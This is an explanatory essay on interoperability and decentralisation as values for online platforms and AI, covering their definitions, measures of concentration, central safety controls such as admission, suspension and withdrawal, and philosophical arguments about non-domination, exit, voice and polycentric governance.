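# Interoperability and decentralisation as values for AI and platforms, and their conflict with central safety controls

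## What interoperability, decentralisation and central safety controls are

Interoperability is the ability of separately run systems to exchange data or use each other's functions. For example, a person with a Gmail address can email a person with an Outlook address, although Google runs one service and Microsoft the other. Decentralisation is the spread of control over a system among parties that can act independently. Email is also decentralised, because many companies, universities and hobbyists run mail servers and none of them can shut down all the others.

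Many engineers, competition regulators and campaigners value interoperability and decentralisation because they make it harder for a few firms to decide what everyone else may do with computers, but they can also weaken safety measures. Nobody controls all of email, so nobody can expel a spammer from it, and each provider has to filter for itself. A phone maker that vets every app in its store can remove a malicious one for all its customers at once, but it can also use that power to keep out a rival. This trade-off recurs in arguments about online platforms, and now about artificial intelligence (AI), where people often misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different things.

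### Interoperability and its kinds

CERRE's *Interoperability in Digital Markets* (2022) defines services as interoperable if they can "work together", so that people can use some common functions across them, typically because the services exchange information. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include regulators as well as Amazon, Apple and Google. The exchange of information often runs through an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed list of requests that one program can send to another, with the data or action that each request returns. An API can offer more than a user sees on screen, such as usage records, or much less. Interoperability is therefore a matter of degree. For example, two messaging apps might exchange plain text but not edits or deletions.

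Horizontal interoperability connects competing services of the same kind, such as Gmail and Outlook. The messaging apps WhatsApp and Signal lacked it when the OECD published *Data portability, interoperability and digital platform competition* (2021). Vertical interoperability connects a platform to services that run on it, such as a phone's operating system to an AI assistant, or a social network to a game that players open inside it. CERRE observes that vertical connections are inherently one-way, because the platform's owner grants access and the other firm receives it. Horizontal connections can also be one-way. Facebook once let people post to Facebook from rival networks but not from Facebook to those rivals, which Britain's competition authority thought may have favoured Facebook.

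Some firms make their products interoperable by choice, often by adopting a shared standard such as Bluetooth, while others do so because the law requires it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act obliges certain gatekeepers (firms that control access between users and other businesses) to connect their messaging services to those of rivals that ask. Even then, the gatekeeper keeps some control. Meta, the only firm so far under this messaging duty, drafts the offer that rivals must accept, and the law covers only "basic functions" (Bourreau and Krämer, 2026, *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services*).

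A third route is to build a product that plugs into an existing one without the maker's permission, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls adversarial interoperability. According to the EFF, Apple's engineers worked out Microsoft Office's file formats for themselves, so Apple's iWork programs could open and save most Office files. A cruder method is screen scraping, in which a program logs in as the user and copies whatever appears on the page. In Communications of the ACM, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow adds a milder variety, indifferent interoperability, in which the original maker doesn't know or care who makes the add-on, as with carmakers and the phone chargers that fit their cigarette lighters.

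The original firm has different powers under each route. A firm that opens an API by choice can usually set conditions and close it again. A legal duty to interoperate gives it fewer grounds to refuse. The firm can respond to an uninvited product only with countermeasures, such as encryption, frequent changes to its own software or a lawsuit, and Doctorow describes the result as a game of cat and mouse.

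Data portability is different from interoperability, though lawmakers often pair them. The OECD defines portability as a user's ability to have a data holder transfer data about that user, in a structured and machine-readable format, to the user or to another service. Portability lets a telephone customer keep her number when she changes networks, while interoperability lets her call people on other networks. Similarly, downloading an archive of her Facebook posts gives a user a copy but does not let her write to her Facebook friends from another service. The two concepts overlap when data is transferred continuously, because the two services must then stay connected.

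Open source is a separate concept, meaning that a program's licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute its code. Signal publishes its code, but that has not connected it to WhatsApp. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also need not connect to anything. Closed products can interoperate, as iWork did with another closed product. Samba, a free program, let Macs and Unix machines share a network with Windows computers even though Microsoft's networking protocol (the rules by which the machines communicate) was proprietary.

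### Decentralisation: who controls what

"Decentralised" is an incomplete description until one knows which part of the system it refers to and what kind of control is at issue. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tried to sort out the confusion in February 2017 in *The meaning of decentralization*, an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. He separated three axes:

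- Architectural: how many physical computers make up the system, and how many of them can break down at once before it fails?
- Political: how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers?
- Logical: does the system behave like one object or like a swarm? Buterin's test is to cut it in half, users and providers included, and see whether both halves keep working.

In Buterin's account, a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronised, is decentralised on the first two axes and centralised on the third, because everyone must agree on a single record. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages on servers close to readers, is architecturally decentralised because its servers are in many places, but one company controls all of them. Losing a server has little effect on the network, but a decision by the company's management can change every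 server.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in blockchain projects, published a reply titled *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*. It argues that only the political axis should be called decentralisation, since engineers already have words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the rest. That seems right for questions about power, and it matches the definition at the head of this section. The physical layout still matters, because it can hide a point of control. Buterin gives the example of a blockchain whose many independent operators have mostly bought hardware from one manufacturer. If somebody bribes or coerces that manufacturer into adding a secret off switch, the operators' independence offers very little protection.

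*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) attempts a more formal definition. It starts from a puzzle about how to classify federated learning, in which each participant trains an AI model on its own data and sends only updates to a central server, which combines them. Machine-learning researchers commonly call this decentralised because the data stay with the participants, but under the network engineer Paul Baran's classic typology it is centralised because every participant depends on one hub.

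Their solution is to require the analyst to name a subject (data, training, the combining of updates) and an anchor (ownership, authority, trust) before judging a whole system. The analyst draws the system as a graph of connected machines, then counts the machines where the subject is found (λ) and the separate centres of ownership or authority to which those machines belong (μ). A subject is distributed if λ is greater than 1, and decentralised with respect to the anchor only if μ is greater than 1.

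In federated learning with one server and four independent participants, the data sit on four machines with four owners, so λ and μ are both 4 for data. One machine with one controller has authority to combine the updates, so both values are 1 for that function. Szeląg and colleagues therefore classify the system as partially decentralised. They also analyse a blockchain in which four machines jointly approve new entries. λ is 4 whoever runs the machines, but μ is 4 if four independent bodies run them and 1 if a single authority controls them all. In the second case, approval is both distributed and centralised.

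The definition is useful mainly because it makes people state what they mean. But a system needs only two centres to satisfy it, even if one runs 99 machines and the other runs one. The analyst also has to supply the facts about ownership. Any machine without a declared owner counts as its own centre, so an undisclosed parent company would make a system look more decentralised than it is. Szeląg and colleagues add two measures of degree, but these concern how easily the network breaks up when machines or links fail, and neither compares how much control each party has.

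If decentralisation is judged by who has control, a system can be interoperable without being decentralised, or decentralised without being interoperable. A phone's operating system has extensive interoperability but very little decentralisation when thousands of outside apps work with it and one company decides which of them may connect and on what terms. Private messaging is the reverse case. Different organisations run WhatsApp and Signal, and neither controls the other, but a user of one cannot write to a user of the other.

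### Two measures of concentration

Suppose five parties hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the control over some system. Economists would usually summarise this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650

The maximum is 10,000, when a single holder has everything. Squaring the shares gives large ones disproportionate weight. A value of 2,650 is close to the 2,500 that four equal holders would produce.

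Blockchain researchers often prefer the Nakamoto coefficient, which Srinivasan and Lee proposed in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017). It is the smallest number of parties that together hold a majority. Here the largest party has 40 per cent and the largest two have 65, so the coefficient is 2. Definitions of a majority differ slightly. The survey *SoK* (2025) uses anything over half and notes that some researchers require 51 per cent. A party with 50.5 per cent would therefore control the system alone under the first definition but not under the second.

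A few invented distributions show what each number leaves out.

| Shares of control (per cent) | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 15, 10, 10 | 2,650 | 2 |
| 51, and 49 parties with 1 each | 2,650 | 1 |
| 50, 50 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 26, 25, and 49 parties with 1 each | 1,350 | 2 |

The first two rows have the same index, yet in the second row one party can outvote everybody else combined. The index has no threshold, so it cannot show where control begins. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the Nakamoto coefficient contains no information about anyone outside the smallest winning group. This is why the coefficient is 2 both in the last row and for a pair of equal partners. It also depends on the threshold at which a coalition takes control, and the right threshold varies from system to system. In some designs for reaching agreement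 between computers, a hostile group with a third of the votes can prevent reliable agreement. By that standard, the party with 40 per cent needs no partner, and the coefficient for the original five falls to 1.

Both numbers depend on identifying the parties correctly. If the holders of 40 and 15 per cent have the same owner, the true shares are 55, 25, 10 and 10, the index rises to 3,850 and the coefficient falls to 1. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025), another survey, also warns that shared ownership or coordination makes the Nakamoto coefficient overstate how decentralised a system is.

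Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) show how much such choices matter in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, which measures holdings of UNI, the token that gives holders votes over the Uniswap exchange. They varied which holders and types of address to count, how to aggregate over time, and whether to merge addresses that belong to one entity. The index ranged from 109 to 2,336, a factor of 21, and they judged every version defensible. The result also depended on which activity they measured. Token transfers between addresses were unconcentrated, while the power to amend the protocol's rules had a Nakamoto coefficient of 2. The addresses with that power were almost entirely different from those that transferred tokens, so measuring transfers alone would have missed most of them.

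### Central safety controls

A central safety control is one party's power to admit, monitor, suspend, change or withdraw a system for the sake of safety. The same power works equally well for other purposes. Doctorow notes that software for blocking Bluetooth accessories known to steal data can also block a competitor's cheaper headphones. Six controls matter most for platforms and AI, and each requires its holder to be able to see or do something specific.

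Admission is the power to decide what may connect or go on sale. Whoever holds it must know who is applying, be able to examine the product or at least the applicant, and control an entry point that applicants cannot bypass. Someone other than the platform can hold this power. CERRE suggests a licensing scheme, overseen by a trusted third party, to screen firms that want access to a platform's functions.

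Monitoring means watching a system while people use it. Whoever does the monitoring must be able to see the content that passes through the system, or at least patterns such as who contacts whom and how often, and must have some way to tell harmful use from ordinary use. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record every request, but it can't see how a copy on a customer's laptop is used unless that copy sends data back. Monitoring doesn't stop harmful use by itself, so it is useful only to someone who can act on what they learn.

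Suspension is a temporary stop. Whoever has the power to suspend must be able to single out the account, device or program at fault and cut off something it continuously needs, such as a login or an access key. Speed and the ability to restore access after a mistake matter more for suspension than for admission.

To update a system, the holder has to know which versions are in use and be able to reach the running copies, which must accept the change. Software makers repair security flaws this way after release. A firm can also use updates to alter an interface that other people's products depend on, and Doctorow complains that connected products and services allow this "without notice or appeal".

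Removing an app from a store prevents new downloads but leaves installed copies working. Withdrawing a system completely also requires finding and disabling every existing copy, or having kept back a part that the copies need to run. Developers of open-weight models have normally done neither.

Control of a scarce input works from further away. Whoever governs the supply of something that a system needs and only a few suppliers make, such as the advanced chips used to train large AI models, can limit the system without inspecting it. They have to know who buys the chips and where they end up, and be able to refuse a sale. Buterin made a related point about blockchains, some of which protect their ledgers by making participants run large amounts of computing hardware, and others by making them deposit coins. He preferred coins, partly because hardware is "easy to detect, regulate, or attack".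 Chips are attractive to a government that wants to oversee AI because they are easy to detect and regulate.

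## Whether openness and dispersal are good in themselves

A government that wants to oversee AI may be glad that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, while a campaigner against monopoly may regret it. They might disagree about the facts, such as how likely those companies are to abuse their position. But they could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether this concentration is good, if the campaigner values spreading control for its own sake.

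Philosophers distinguish several ways something can be good. It has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, as many people think happiness is. It has instrumental value if it is worth having for its effects, as a vaccine is. It has constitutive value if it is part of another good. An honest vote count, for example, is part of a fair election rather than a cause of one.

If decentralisation has intrinsic value, a network with many controllers is to that extent better than a network with one, even if nobody is safer or freer as a result. If its value is instrumental, that value depends entirely on results such as prices, outages and abuses. On the constitutive view, part of being free is not being in somebody else's power, and a system's design can help to protect people from that power. The same three views can be taken of interoperability.

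Even committed advocates hesitate to call decentralisation good in itself. Danny O'Brien works for the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, which promotes decentralised alternatives to the big technology companies. In *Decentralization and Why it Matters*, a magazine issue that Masnick (2025) edited, O'Brien asks whether decentralisation is a "terminal value", meaning a goal rather than a method. He concludes that it rests on a more basic value he calls cognitive liberty, which is control over one's own thinking, including the computers one thinks with. A person can write anything in a note on her own hard drive, but a company that stores the note for her could object to it and delete it. That power troubles O'Brien even if the company never uses it, which puts him closer to the constitutive view than to the instrumental one.

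### Two networks that treat people alike

Imagine two social networks with the same features, prices and rules. One belongs to a company whose owner can rewrite the terms of use at any time, and users who leave lose their contacts. The other is a federation of forty servers. Its terms change only through a procedure that users know and can challenge, and anyone can move to another server and keep their contacts. For ten years the company's owner leaves the terms alone, and both networks remove the same posts and show the same adverts. Suppose also that the company's users never worry about the owner, who would never have used the power to rewrite the terms.

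The outcomes are the same, so someone who counts only outcomes has no reason to prefer the federation. The philosopher Philip Pettit does, because he understands freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if it is never used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes his definition: people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The company's users lack some of that freedom from the day they join. *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* (Allen, Frankel and colleagues, 2023) repeats Pettit's comparison with a horse that has free rein: it goes where it likes, but the rider can tighten the reins again.

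Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, he said the Romans considered anyone with a master unfree, however kind the master was. Modern republicans (philosophers in this tradition, unrelated to the American party) add the case of a slave who suffers fewer beatings because he has learned to read his master's moods. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would be growing freer, yet most people would say he was just coping better.

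Republican theorists treat domination as a matter of degree, and using a social network is nothing like slavery. Joseph Priestley's 1769 complaint about Britain's lightly governed American colonies may be a better comparison. He argued that the power that let Parliament take one penny from the colonists would also let it take their last penny. Similarly, a platform owner who can change one harmless term of service without asking anyone can usually change the rest.

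In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) applies the argument to the companies that develop AI systems and the people those systems affect. She describes domination as a moral wrong because people under someone's uncontrolled power do not control their own choices. If she is right, the company in the thought experiment has already wronged its users, although none of them could identify an injury.

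Critics such as the philosopher Ian Carter doubt that domination is a separate wrong. They think the term is an obscure way of describing how secure people are against interference. On this view, if the owner will certainly never interfere, the users are perfectly secure and lack no freedom. Pettit replies that a subject can become more secure either by making the master kinder or by reducing the master's power, and that republicans want the second. His reply shows that concern about domination and concern about security recommend different reforms, but not that a perfectly reliable owner leaves anyone unfree. A reader who feels no unease about the kindly master can accept Pettit's description of the case and deny that it matters.

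Outside the thought experiment, the disagreement is usually smaller, because companies can be sold and the new owner acquires the power. Someone who judges by outcomes can object to that risk without appealing to domination. The two views differ most clearly when an owner is unusually trustworthy, which is also when people are most inclined to leave a safety control to one party.

The intrinsic view is harder to defend. Suppose the federation splits its forty servers into four hundred, each with its own operator, while everyone's service, safety, rights and options stay the same. Control is now more widely spread, but it is hard to name anything that has improved. The example has to hold everything else fixed because a defender could otherwise reply that the extra dispersal was good but outweighed by something else.

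One objection to non-domination is that family life is good even though parents have arbitrary power over their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same method to respond, suggesting that we ask whether family life would be worse if parents had less arbitrary power and everything else stayed the same. The history of children's rights suggests that it would be better. Non-domination therefore passes this test, unlike the mere number of controllers.

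### Central power that is not arbitrary

The constitutive view supports decentralisation less than it first appears to, because Pettit objects to arbitrary power, and a single party can hold power that isn't arbitrary. On one definition used by republican theorists, the procedural one, power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. On another, the democratic one, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he is carrying out her instructions.

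A company that can suspend accounts for spreading malicious software has discretionary power, but whether that power is arbitrary depends on the checks on it. Republican theorists usually ask that those who hold such power give public reasons for their decisions, that everyone affected have an equal chance to contest them, and that an impartial body hear appeals. A central safety control could meet all of these conditions, though few companies would accept them voluntarily. Allen and colleagues argue that a regulated monopoly, such as a public utility, may leave people less open to domination than unregulated competition does, because public authority counteracts its market power.

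Having many controllers does not guarantee freedom either. If each of the forty server operators could expel users on a whim, each would be a small master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a master becomes less of a master only if something curbs his arbitrary power or his subjects' dependence on him. Interoperability mostly reduces dependence, because a user who can reach the same friends from another server needs her present operator less. Decentralisation can limit the power itself, by requiring several parties to agree before the rules change for everybody.

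Shared control also makes the majority a potential master. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, respond to the philosopher Thomas Simpson, who argues that republican freedom defeats itself. If the people can control the state, he reasons, then the people acting together have dominating control over each individual. The federation faces a small version of this problem, since its members could vote to impose terms that an unpopular minority hates. The traditional republican safeguards are entrenched rights, separated powers and the opportunity to contest decisions, and a protocol provides none of these unless somebody builds them around it.

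### Exit, voice and overlapping authorities

Some writers value these architectures for what they let people do. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that serves people badly. Exit is leaving it, and voice is trying to change it from within, by complaint, protest or vote. The possibility of exit can make managers listen, but exit can also remove the people who would have complained. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries, partly because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

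Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats the ability to leave an AI provider as a civic right. An AI system becomes useful to a particular person through months of conversations and corrections, which users currently can't take to a competitor. Stanger argues that they should be able to, as they already can with a phone number. In her view, portability turns other principles of good governance into rights, since a person who cannot leave is "a subject". She also writes that "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship", sharing Pettit's indifference to good intentions.

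Stanger's alternative is a federation of AI systems run by local institutions, an idea she takes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford. A county historical society, for example, might keep a system trained on old deeds and newspapers. The system would cite the box and folder where it found the source for each answer, run under a cap on its computing power, and shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. Stanger would start with 100 to 150 civil-society institutions, such as public libraries, at a cost of about $1–1.5 billion over three years.

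She says that none of this is hypothetical, and her best example is from Taiwan. In 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs asked 447 citizens, recruited by text-message lottery, how platforms should respond to deepfake investment scams. Support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points after they discussed the trade-offs, while nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. New anti-fraud legislation reflected their concerns within months. This is good evidence that a government can give citizens a voice in the rules for platforms, but weak evidence for federation, because a national ministry ran the exercise.

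Stanger's plan also includes some central control. She wants the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen, to be available only to people who prove their identity and location. Somebody would have to decide which capabilities to restrict, and a local steward that ignored the decision would undermine it for everyone.

A right to leave can't achieve everything that Stanger expects of it. Allen and colleagues describe a dystopia that they call "exitocracy", in which people's only influence is to move between walled gardens that oligarchs control, and switching costs are high. Lowering those costs would make that world more bearable, but people would still have no say in how any of the oligarchs ruled, so they would need voice too.

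The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and other shared resources governed by their users, in some places for centuries. She found communities in Switzerland, Spain, Japan, the Philippines and elsewhere that had managed this without state regulation or private ownership, as well as many that had failed. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource without one or the other. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* identifies some features of the communities that succeeded. The people who made decisions about the resource also used it and lived with the consequences. They noticed rule-breaking in the course of their own work, so monitoring took little extra effort, and they learned whether the rules suited local conditions. They also had several overlapping ways to enforce the rules, so if one failed, the others still worked.

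In polycentric governance, several centres of decision each have limited responsibilities and their own rules, and some can be at a higher level than others. In eastern Spain, for example, associations of irrigators share out the water within each canal and check on their own members. Disputes between communities go to a tribunal that has met on Thursday mornings outside Valencia's cathedral for at least five centuries.

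The Cosmos Institute, which funds AI prototypes and runs fellowships, would apply this model to the use of AI. Oncologists learn how an AI tool behaves in cancer care by working with it, so their professional bodies should set norms for it. Insurers could charge more to doctors who ignore those norms, and hospitals could refuse to buy tools that fall short. In its essay, the institute defends these institutions against campaigners who would hand AI to "communities". It asks who would define the community, what would stop an articulate minority from taking it over, and who would pay for the computers and settle disputes about data. It also notes that Tocqueville thought a decentralised community could be unfree because of the pressure to conform. For the institute, the important thing is that powerful bodies answer to more than one authority at a time.

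A reader pointed out a weakness in the irrigation analogy in the comments. Fishers want the fish to last, but taxi drivers who judge the safety of driverless cars may want the cars to fail. The essay also concedes that professional bodies, however many there are, cannot break up the concentration of the most powerful models in a few companies. It leaves governments to protect those models from theft and to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

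Subsidiarity is the principle that the most local body able to do a job properly should do it. It has roots in Catholic social teaching, and the European Union's treaties contain a version. It can justify centralising as well as decentralising, because a higher body should step in where the local one can't or won't do the job. The Next System Project's *Why is decentralization a key principle of system design?* gives the example of American states whose independence from Washington let them deny Black citizens their legal rights until the federal government intervened.

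### Judging by human flourishing

Allen and colleagues try to put these considerations into one framework. They wrote in March 2023, soon after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose managers had promised new forms of governance but had not kept proper records or accounts. They judge a technology by its contribution to human flourishing, which they think requires both freedom from interference and a share in governing common life. They then match five of the values that make up flourishing with features that blockchain developers advertise, and look for gaps.

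| Value | Feature that developers offer | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | Trustlessness: the system works without anyone's good faith | Fraud and exploitation can continue in the economy around it |
| Self-determination | User control over data and identity | People short of money may have to sell their privacy |
| Egalitarian pluralism: people of different kinds control their own lives as equals | Decentralisation | Intermediaries can keep their power, and members can split into factions |
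| Capacity to coordinate | Coordination without middlemen | Powerful groups can coordinate against everyone else |
| Collective ownership | Shared control of digital assets | One vote per coin favours the rich |

Allen and colleagues treat decentralisation as an imperfect means to egalitarian pluralism and call it "by no means sufficient". They recommend experiments under what they call prudent vigilance, in which developers state their goals, set up a body to oversee the experiment, publish what went wrong and accept democratic oversight. This lets developers try a technology before anyone has proved it safe, without assuming it is safe just because no one has proved it harmful.

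The framework is more useful for exposing weak claims than for settling conflicts. It does not rank its values, and its advice is to look for designs that serve all of them before arguing about trade-offs. That is sensible where such designs exist, but there may be no time to look for them when a dangerous system is already in use and only a central power could stop it. The method of learning from mistakes also works only if people can reverse the mistakes or at least survive them.

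### Power that nobody answers for

In 1970 Jo Freeman, a founder of Chicago's first women's liberation group, gave a talk about the movement's preference for groups without leaders or formal structure. The published version, *The tyranny of structurelessness* (Freeman, 2001), argues that every group has some structure. If members don't set one up openly, one grows out of friendships. The friends talk between meetings, listen to each other more attentively and settle matters before anyone else hears of them. Members outside the circle can't challenge its power, because officially it has none. Something similar can happen in an open-source project with no written rules, where everyone may propose a change but a few old friends decide which changes go in.

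Freeman also accepts that keeping power very diffuse can prevent anyone from dominating a group, but she says it makes the group ineffective. Her remedy is to assign authority to particular people for particular tasks, make them answerable to those who chose them, rotate the jobs and spread authority as widely as is reasonable. She therefore criticises informality more than decentralisation. Some anarchists rejected the remedy. Black Rose's *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) called her article destructive, and Jason McQuinn argued that groups with formal structures do no better. He may be right about some of them, but members of a formal group can at least find out who is supposed to be in charge.

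Nathan Schneider, who studies media at the University of Colorado Boulder, finds in *Decentralization* (2019) that people use the word "decentralisation" less as a technical term than as rhetoric, which draws attention to some parts of a proposed social order and away from others. New Public's *A visual guide to decentralization* illustrates the problem with a public park, where visitors appear to regulate themselves but publicly funded institutions mow the grass, write the rules and sometimes send the police. Schneider wants people who propose decentralisation to be specific about it and to plan ways to hold central power to account when it returns. A definition that names both the function and its controllers, as Szeląg and colleagues propose, would meet the first demand but not the second.

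Robin Berjon, who has about thirty years' experience of open standards, makes a similar argument from inside the movement. In *Decent Imaginaries* he argues that no technology can produce decentralisation on its own. His example is git, a program that lets every programmer keep a full copy of a project and its history. Git needs no central server, but it came without good tools for working together, and programmers gathered on GitHub, a single company's website. Berjon concludes that a protocol must protect people from imposed authority and also make it easy for them to organise and set their own rules.

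Berjon defines decentralisation as the degree of agency that people have over the systems that affect them. Defined this way, it is almost bound to be good, but a network of a thousand servers whose users have no say would hardly count as decentralised. If we keep to the plainer meaning, the spread of control, we can ask whether a given spread gives people any agency.

Responsibility is harder to assign in dispersed systems. Suppose a university releases an AI model, a hobbyist retrains it to answer medical questions, a hosting firm rents out access, and a start-up uses it to build an app that recommends a fatal dose. Each contributor can truthfully say that the death also required the others, and each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. It is separate from whether more contributors make harm more likely, because even after a single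 death, the family will want to know who is answerable.

One reply is that responsibility is also spread across many people in a large company. Maas finds accountability gaps between AI developers and the people their systems affect, partly because no one can fully explain what the systems do. Still, a family can sue a company without working out which employee was at fault, which is an advantage of having one owner. A better reply is to assign duties by role before anything goes wrong. The host might have to act on reports of danger, and the app's maker might have to test it on medical questions. Much as in Freeman's remedy, particular people then answer for particular tasks. But a duty is of little use unless someone can enforce it, so a dispersed system needs some authority that its members can't ignore.

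### What the constitutive view commits its holder to

The constitutive view survives these objections in a limited form. Part of freedom is that nobody has uncontrolled power over anybody else. Decentralisation and interoperability are part of that freedom when they remove such power. Otherwise, they have only the instrumental value of their effects. People who are unmoved by the kindly master will hold the instrumental view in all cases, and the thought experiment does not force them to give it up.

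Anyone who holds the constitutive view has to say who has power over whom in a given system, and by what means, rather than just count its servers. They also have to accept evidence about which arrangements work. Pettit (2010), in *On the Promotion of Liberty*, wholly agreed with critics that choosing institutions to protect freedom requires empirical research. A statute, an independent regulator or a right of appeal might control an owner better than a federation would, and someone who values non-domination should then prefer it.

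Freedom is also one good among others. A community could regulate every detail of its members' lives under impeccable rules. Nobody in it would hold arbitrary power, but few people would want to live there. A danger may also be grave enough to justify leaving one party with power that nobody can yet control properly. A defender of non-domination can accept this, but has to count it as a loss of freedom, even if the party behaves perfectly, and keep looking for ways to reduce that loss.

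Suppose that the well-behaved owner of the company's network offers to let an independent panel overturn any change to the terms, and everyone knows that the panel will never have to act. If the panel costs anything, someone who counts only outcomes should decline the offer, but someone who values non-domination has a reason to pay for it, because the users gain some freedom as soon as the panel has this power.

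## How they limit power, and which harms they leave unchecked

Most campaigners for interoperability worry more about what companies do with their power than about whether that power is arbitrary. They expect a company to treat its users better if those users can easily leave. How much better depends on what users would lose by leaving.

### What it costs to leave

A service has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. A messaging app is useless to someone whose friends don't have it, and becomes more useful with each friend who joins. Switching costs are what people give up by changing services. On a social network these include the time it takes to learn a new app, but the largest is usually losing contact with the friends, customers and communities who stay behind. Doctorow argues in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that network effects made the big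 technology companies big and that switching costs keep them that way.

Suppose a user rates the trouble of moving to an otherwise equally good rival at 5 and the loss of her contacts at 40. Her present platform can then impose harm of up to 45 on her, through intrusive adverts or neglected moderation, without losing her. If interoperability keeps 90 per cent of those contacts reachable from the rival, she would lose contacts worth only 4, and the limit falls to 5 + 4 = 9. She benefits even if she never moves, as long as the platform knows that she could. Data portability would reduce the trouble of moving, the other 5, for example by transferring her photos for her.

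The 40 falls as her contacts leave. If contacts worth 20 have already moved to the rival, she loses 25 by leaving, and her friends then lose less if they follow. In *Social Quitting*, Doctorow (2023) uses this process to explain why networks such as MySpace and Friendster emptied as quickly as they had filled. Until it starts, though, people can be stuck on a service they all dislike, because they would have to leave together. In his newsletter, Pluralistic, Doctorow describes them as holding each other hostage, and gives the example of a parent who stays on Facebook because of a child's Little League team.

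Facebook faced the same obstacle when it opened to the general public in 2006, since most of the people it wanted were on MySpace. It gave them a bot that logged in to MySpace with their passwords, copied their waiting messages into Facebook and posted their replies. Once Facebook was dominant, it sued companies that tried to help people stay in touch with their Facebook friends from outside Facebook. A company with captive users tends to shift value from them to its advertisers, and later from the advertisers to itself, a pattern Doctorow calls "enshittification".

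Doctorow wants to combine two remedies. The first is laws such as the Digital Markets Act, which can force a large platform to open an interface. But the platform will sometimes have a good reason to close it, such as a data theft in progress, and can also invent one. Outsiders struggle to tell the difference because the engineers who understand the system work for the platform. The second remedy is therefore legal protection for people who connect their products without permission, so that a platform that cheats on its legal duty has to contend with unauthorised connections instead.

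Doctorow's example is from Massachusetts, where voters in 2012 required carmakers to give independent mechanics access to the diagnostic data on their cars' wired networks. The carmakers moved the data to wireless networks, which the rule did not cover. Voters closed that gap in 2020, the carmakers went to court, and two years later the new rule was still not in force. Doctorow thinks a few bright students who were free to decode the data could have ended the dispute much sooner. He accepts that some products made without the original company's permission harm users, and suggests that a court-appointed official could separate genuine complaints about them from pretexts.

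In *Tech Monopolies and the Insufficient Necessity of Interoperability*, Doctorow (2021) also objects to letting a company overrule its customers for their own protection. He says this "works great, but fails badly". For example, a security measure that keeps thieves out of a customer's backups can also lock her out if she forgets to transfer a file when she replaces her device.

In *Protocols, Not Platforms*, a 2019 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Mike Masnick proposes replacing platforms with protocols that no company owns. His model is email. A Gmail user who dislikes Google's privacy practices can move to Proton Mail and still write to everyone who stayed, so Google has a strong incentive to treat its users well. If social networks worked this way, a newcomer could offer a better interface or filter to people who were already connected, without building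 a new Facebook. Leaving Gmail is a little harder than Masnick makes it sound, because a gmail.com address stays with Google and its owner has to tell everybody the new one.

### What happened when regulators opened markets

Telephone customers in many countries can keep their numbers when they switch companies. Kirkwood (2025), in *Making Platforms Accountable Empowering Users & Creating Safety*, a report for the British campaign Open Rights Group, describes the procedure in the United Kingdom. The customer gets a code from her old company and gives it to the new one, which transfers the number within one working day. Because countries introduced this right at different times, economists can compare markets before and after its introduction.

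On average, portability seems to have helped smaller companies. Researchers who followed 218 mobile operators in 52 countries over six years found that small firms gained market share relative to large ones. In a preliminary study, Keller, Miller and Wei also report evidence that portability reduces concentration, though it widens the profitability gap between the market leader and its rivals.

South Korea designed its number portability reform to weaken SK Telecom, the largest mobile company. From January 2004, the regulator let SK Telecom's customers keep their numbers when they switched companies, and it gave other companies' customers the same right later. Techdirt's *Korean Local Number Portability Results* (2004) gives an early count of 82,917 people who had switched, all of them from SK Telecom. Korean numbers also began with a prefix that identified the company, and SK Telecom had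 spent years marketing its 011 prefix as a premium brand. In *The Analysis of Effect of New Mobile Number System*, Park, Oh and Lee (2004) found that the reforms reduced SK Telecom's market share, and that a common prefix for all companies had a larger effect than staggered portability. Lee worked for KTF, one of SK Telecom's rivals, so an independent check would be useful.

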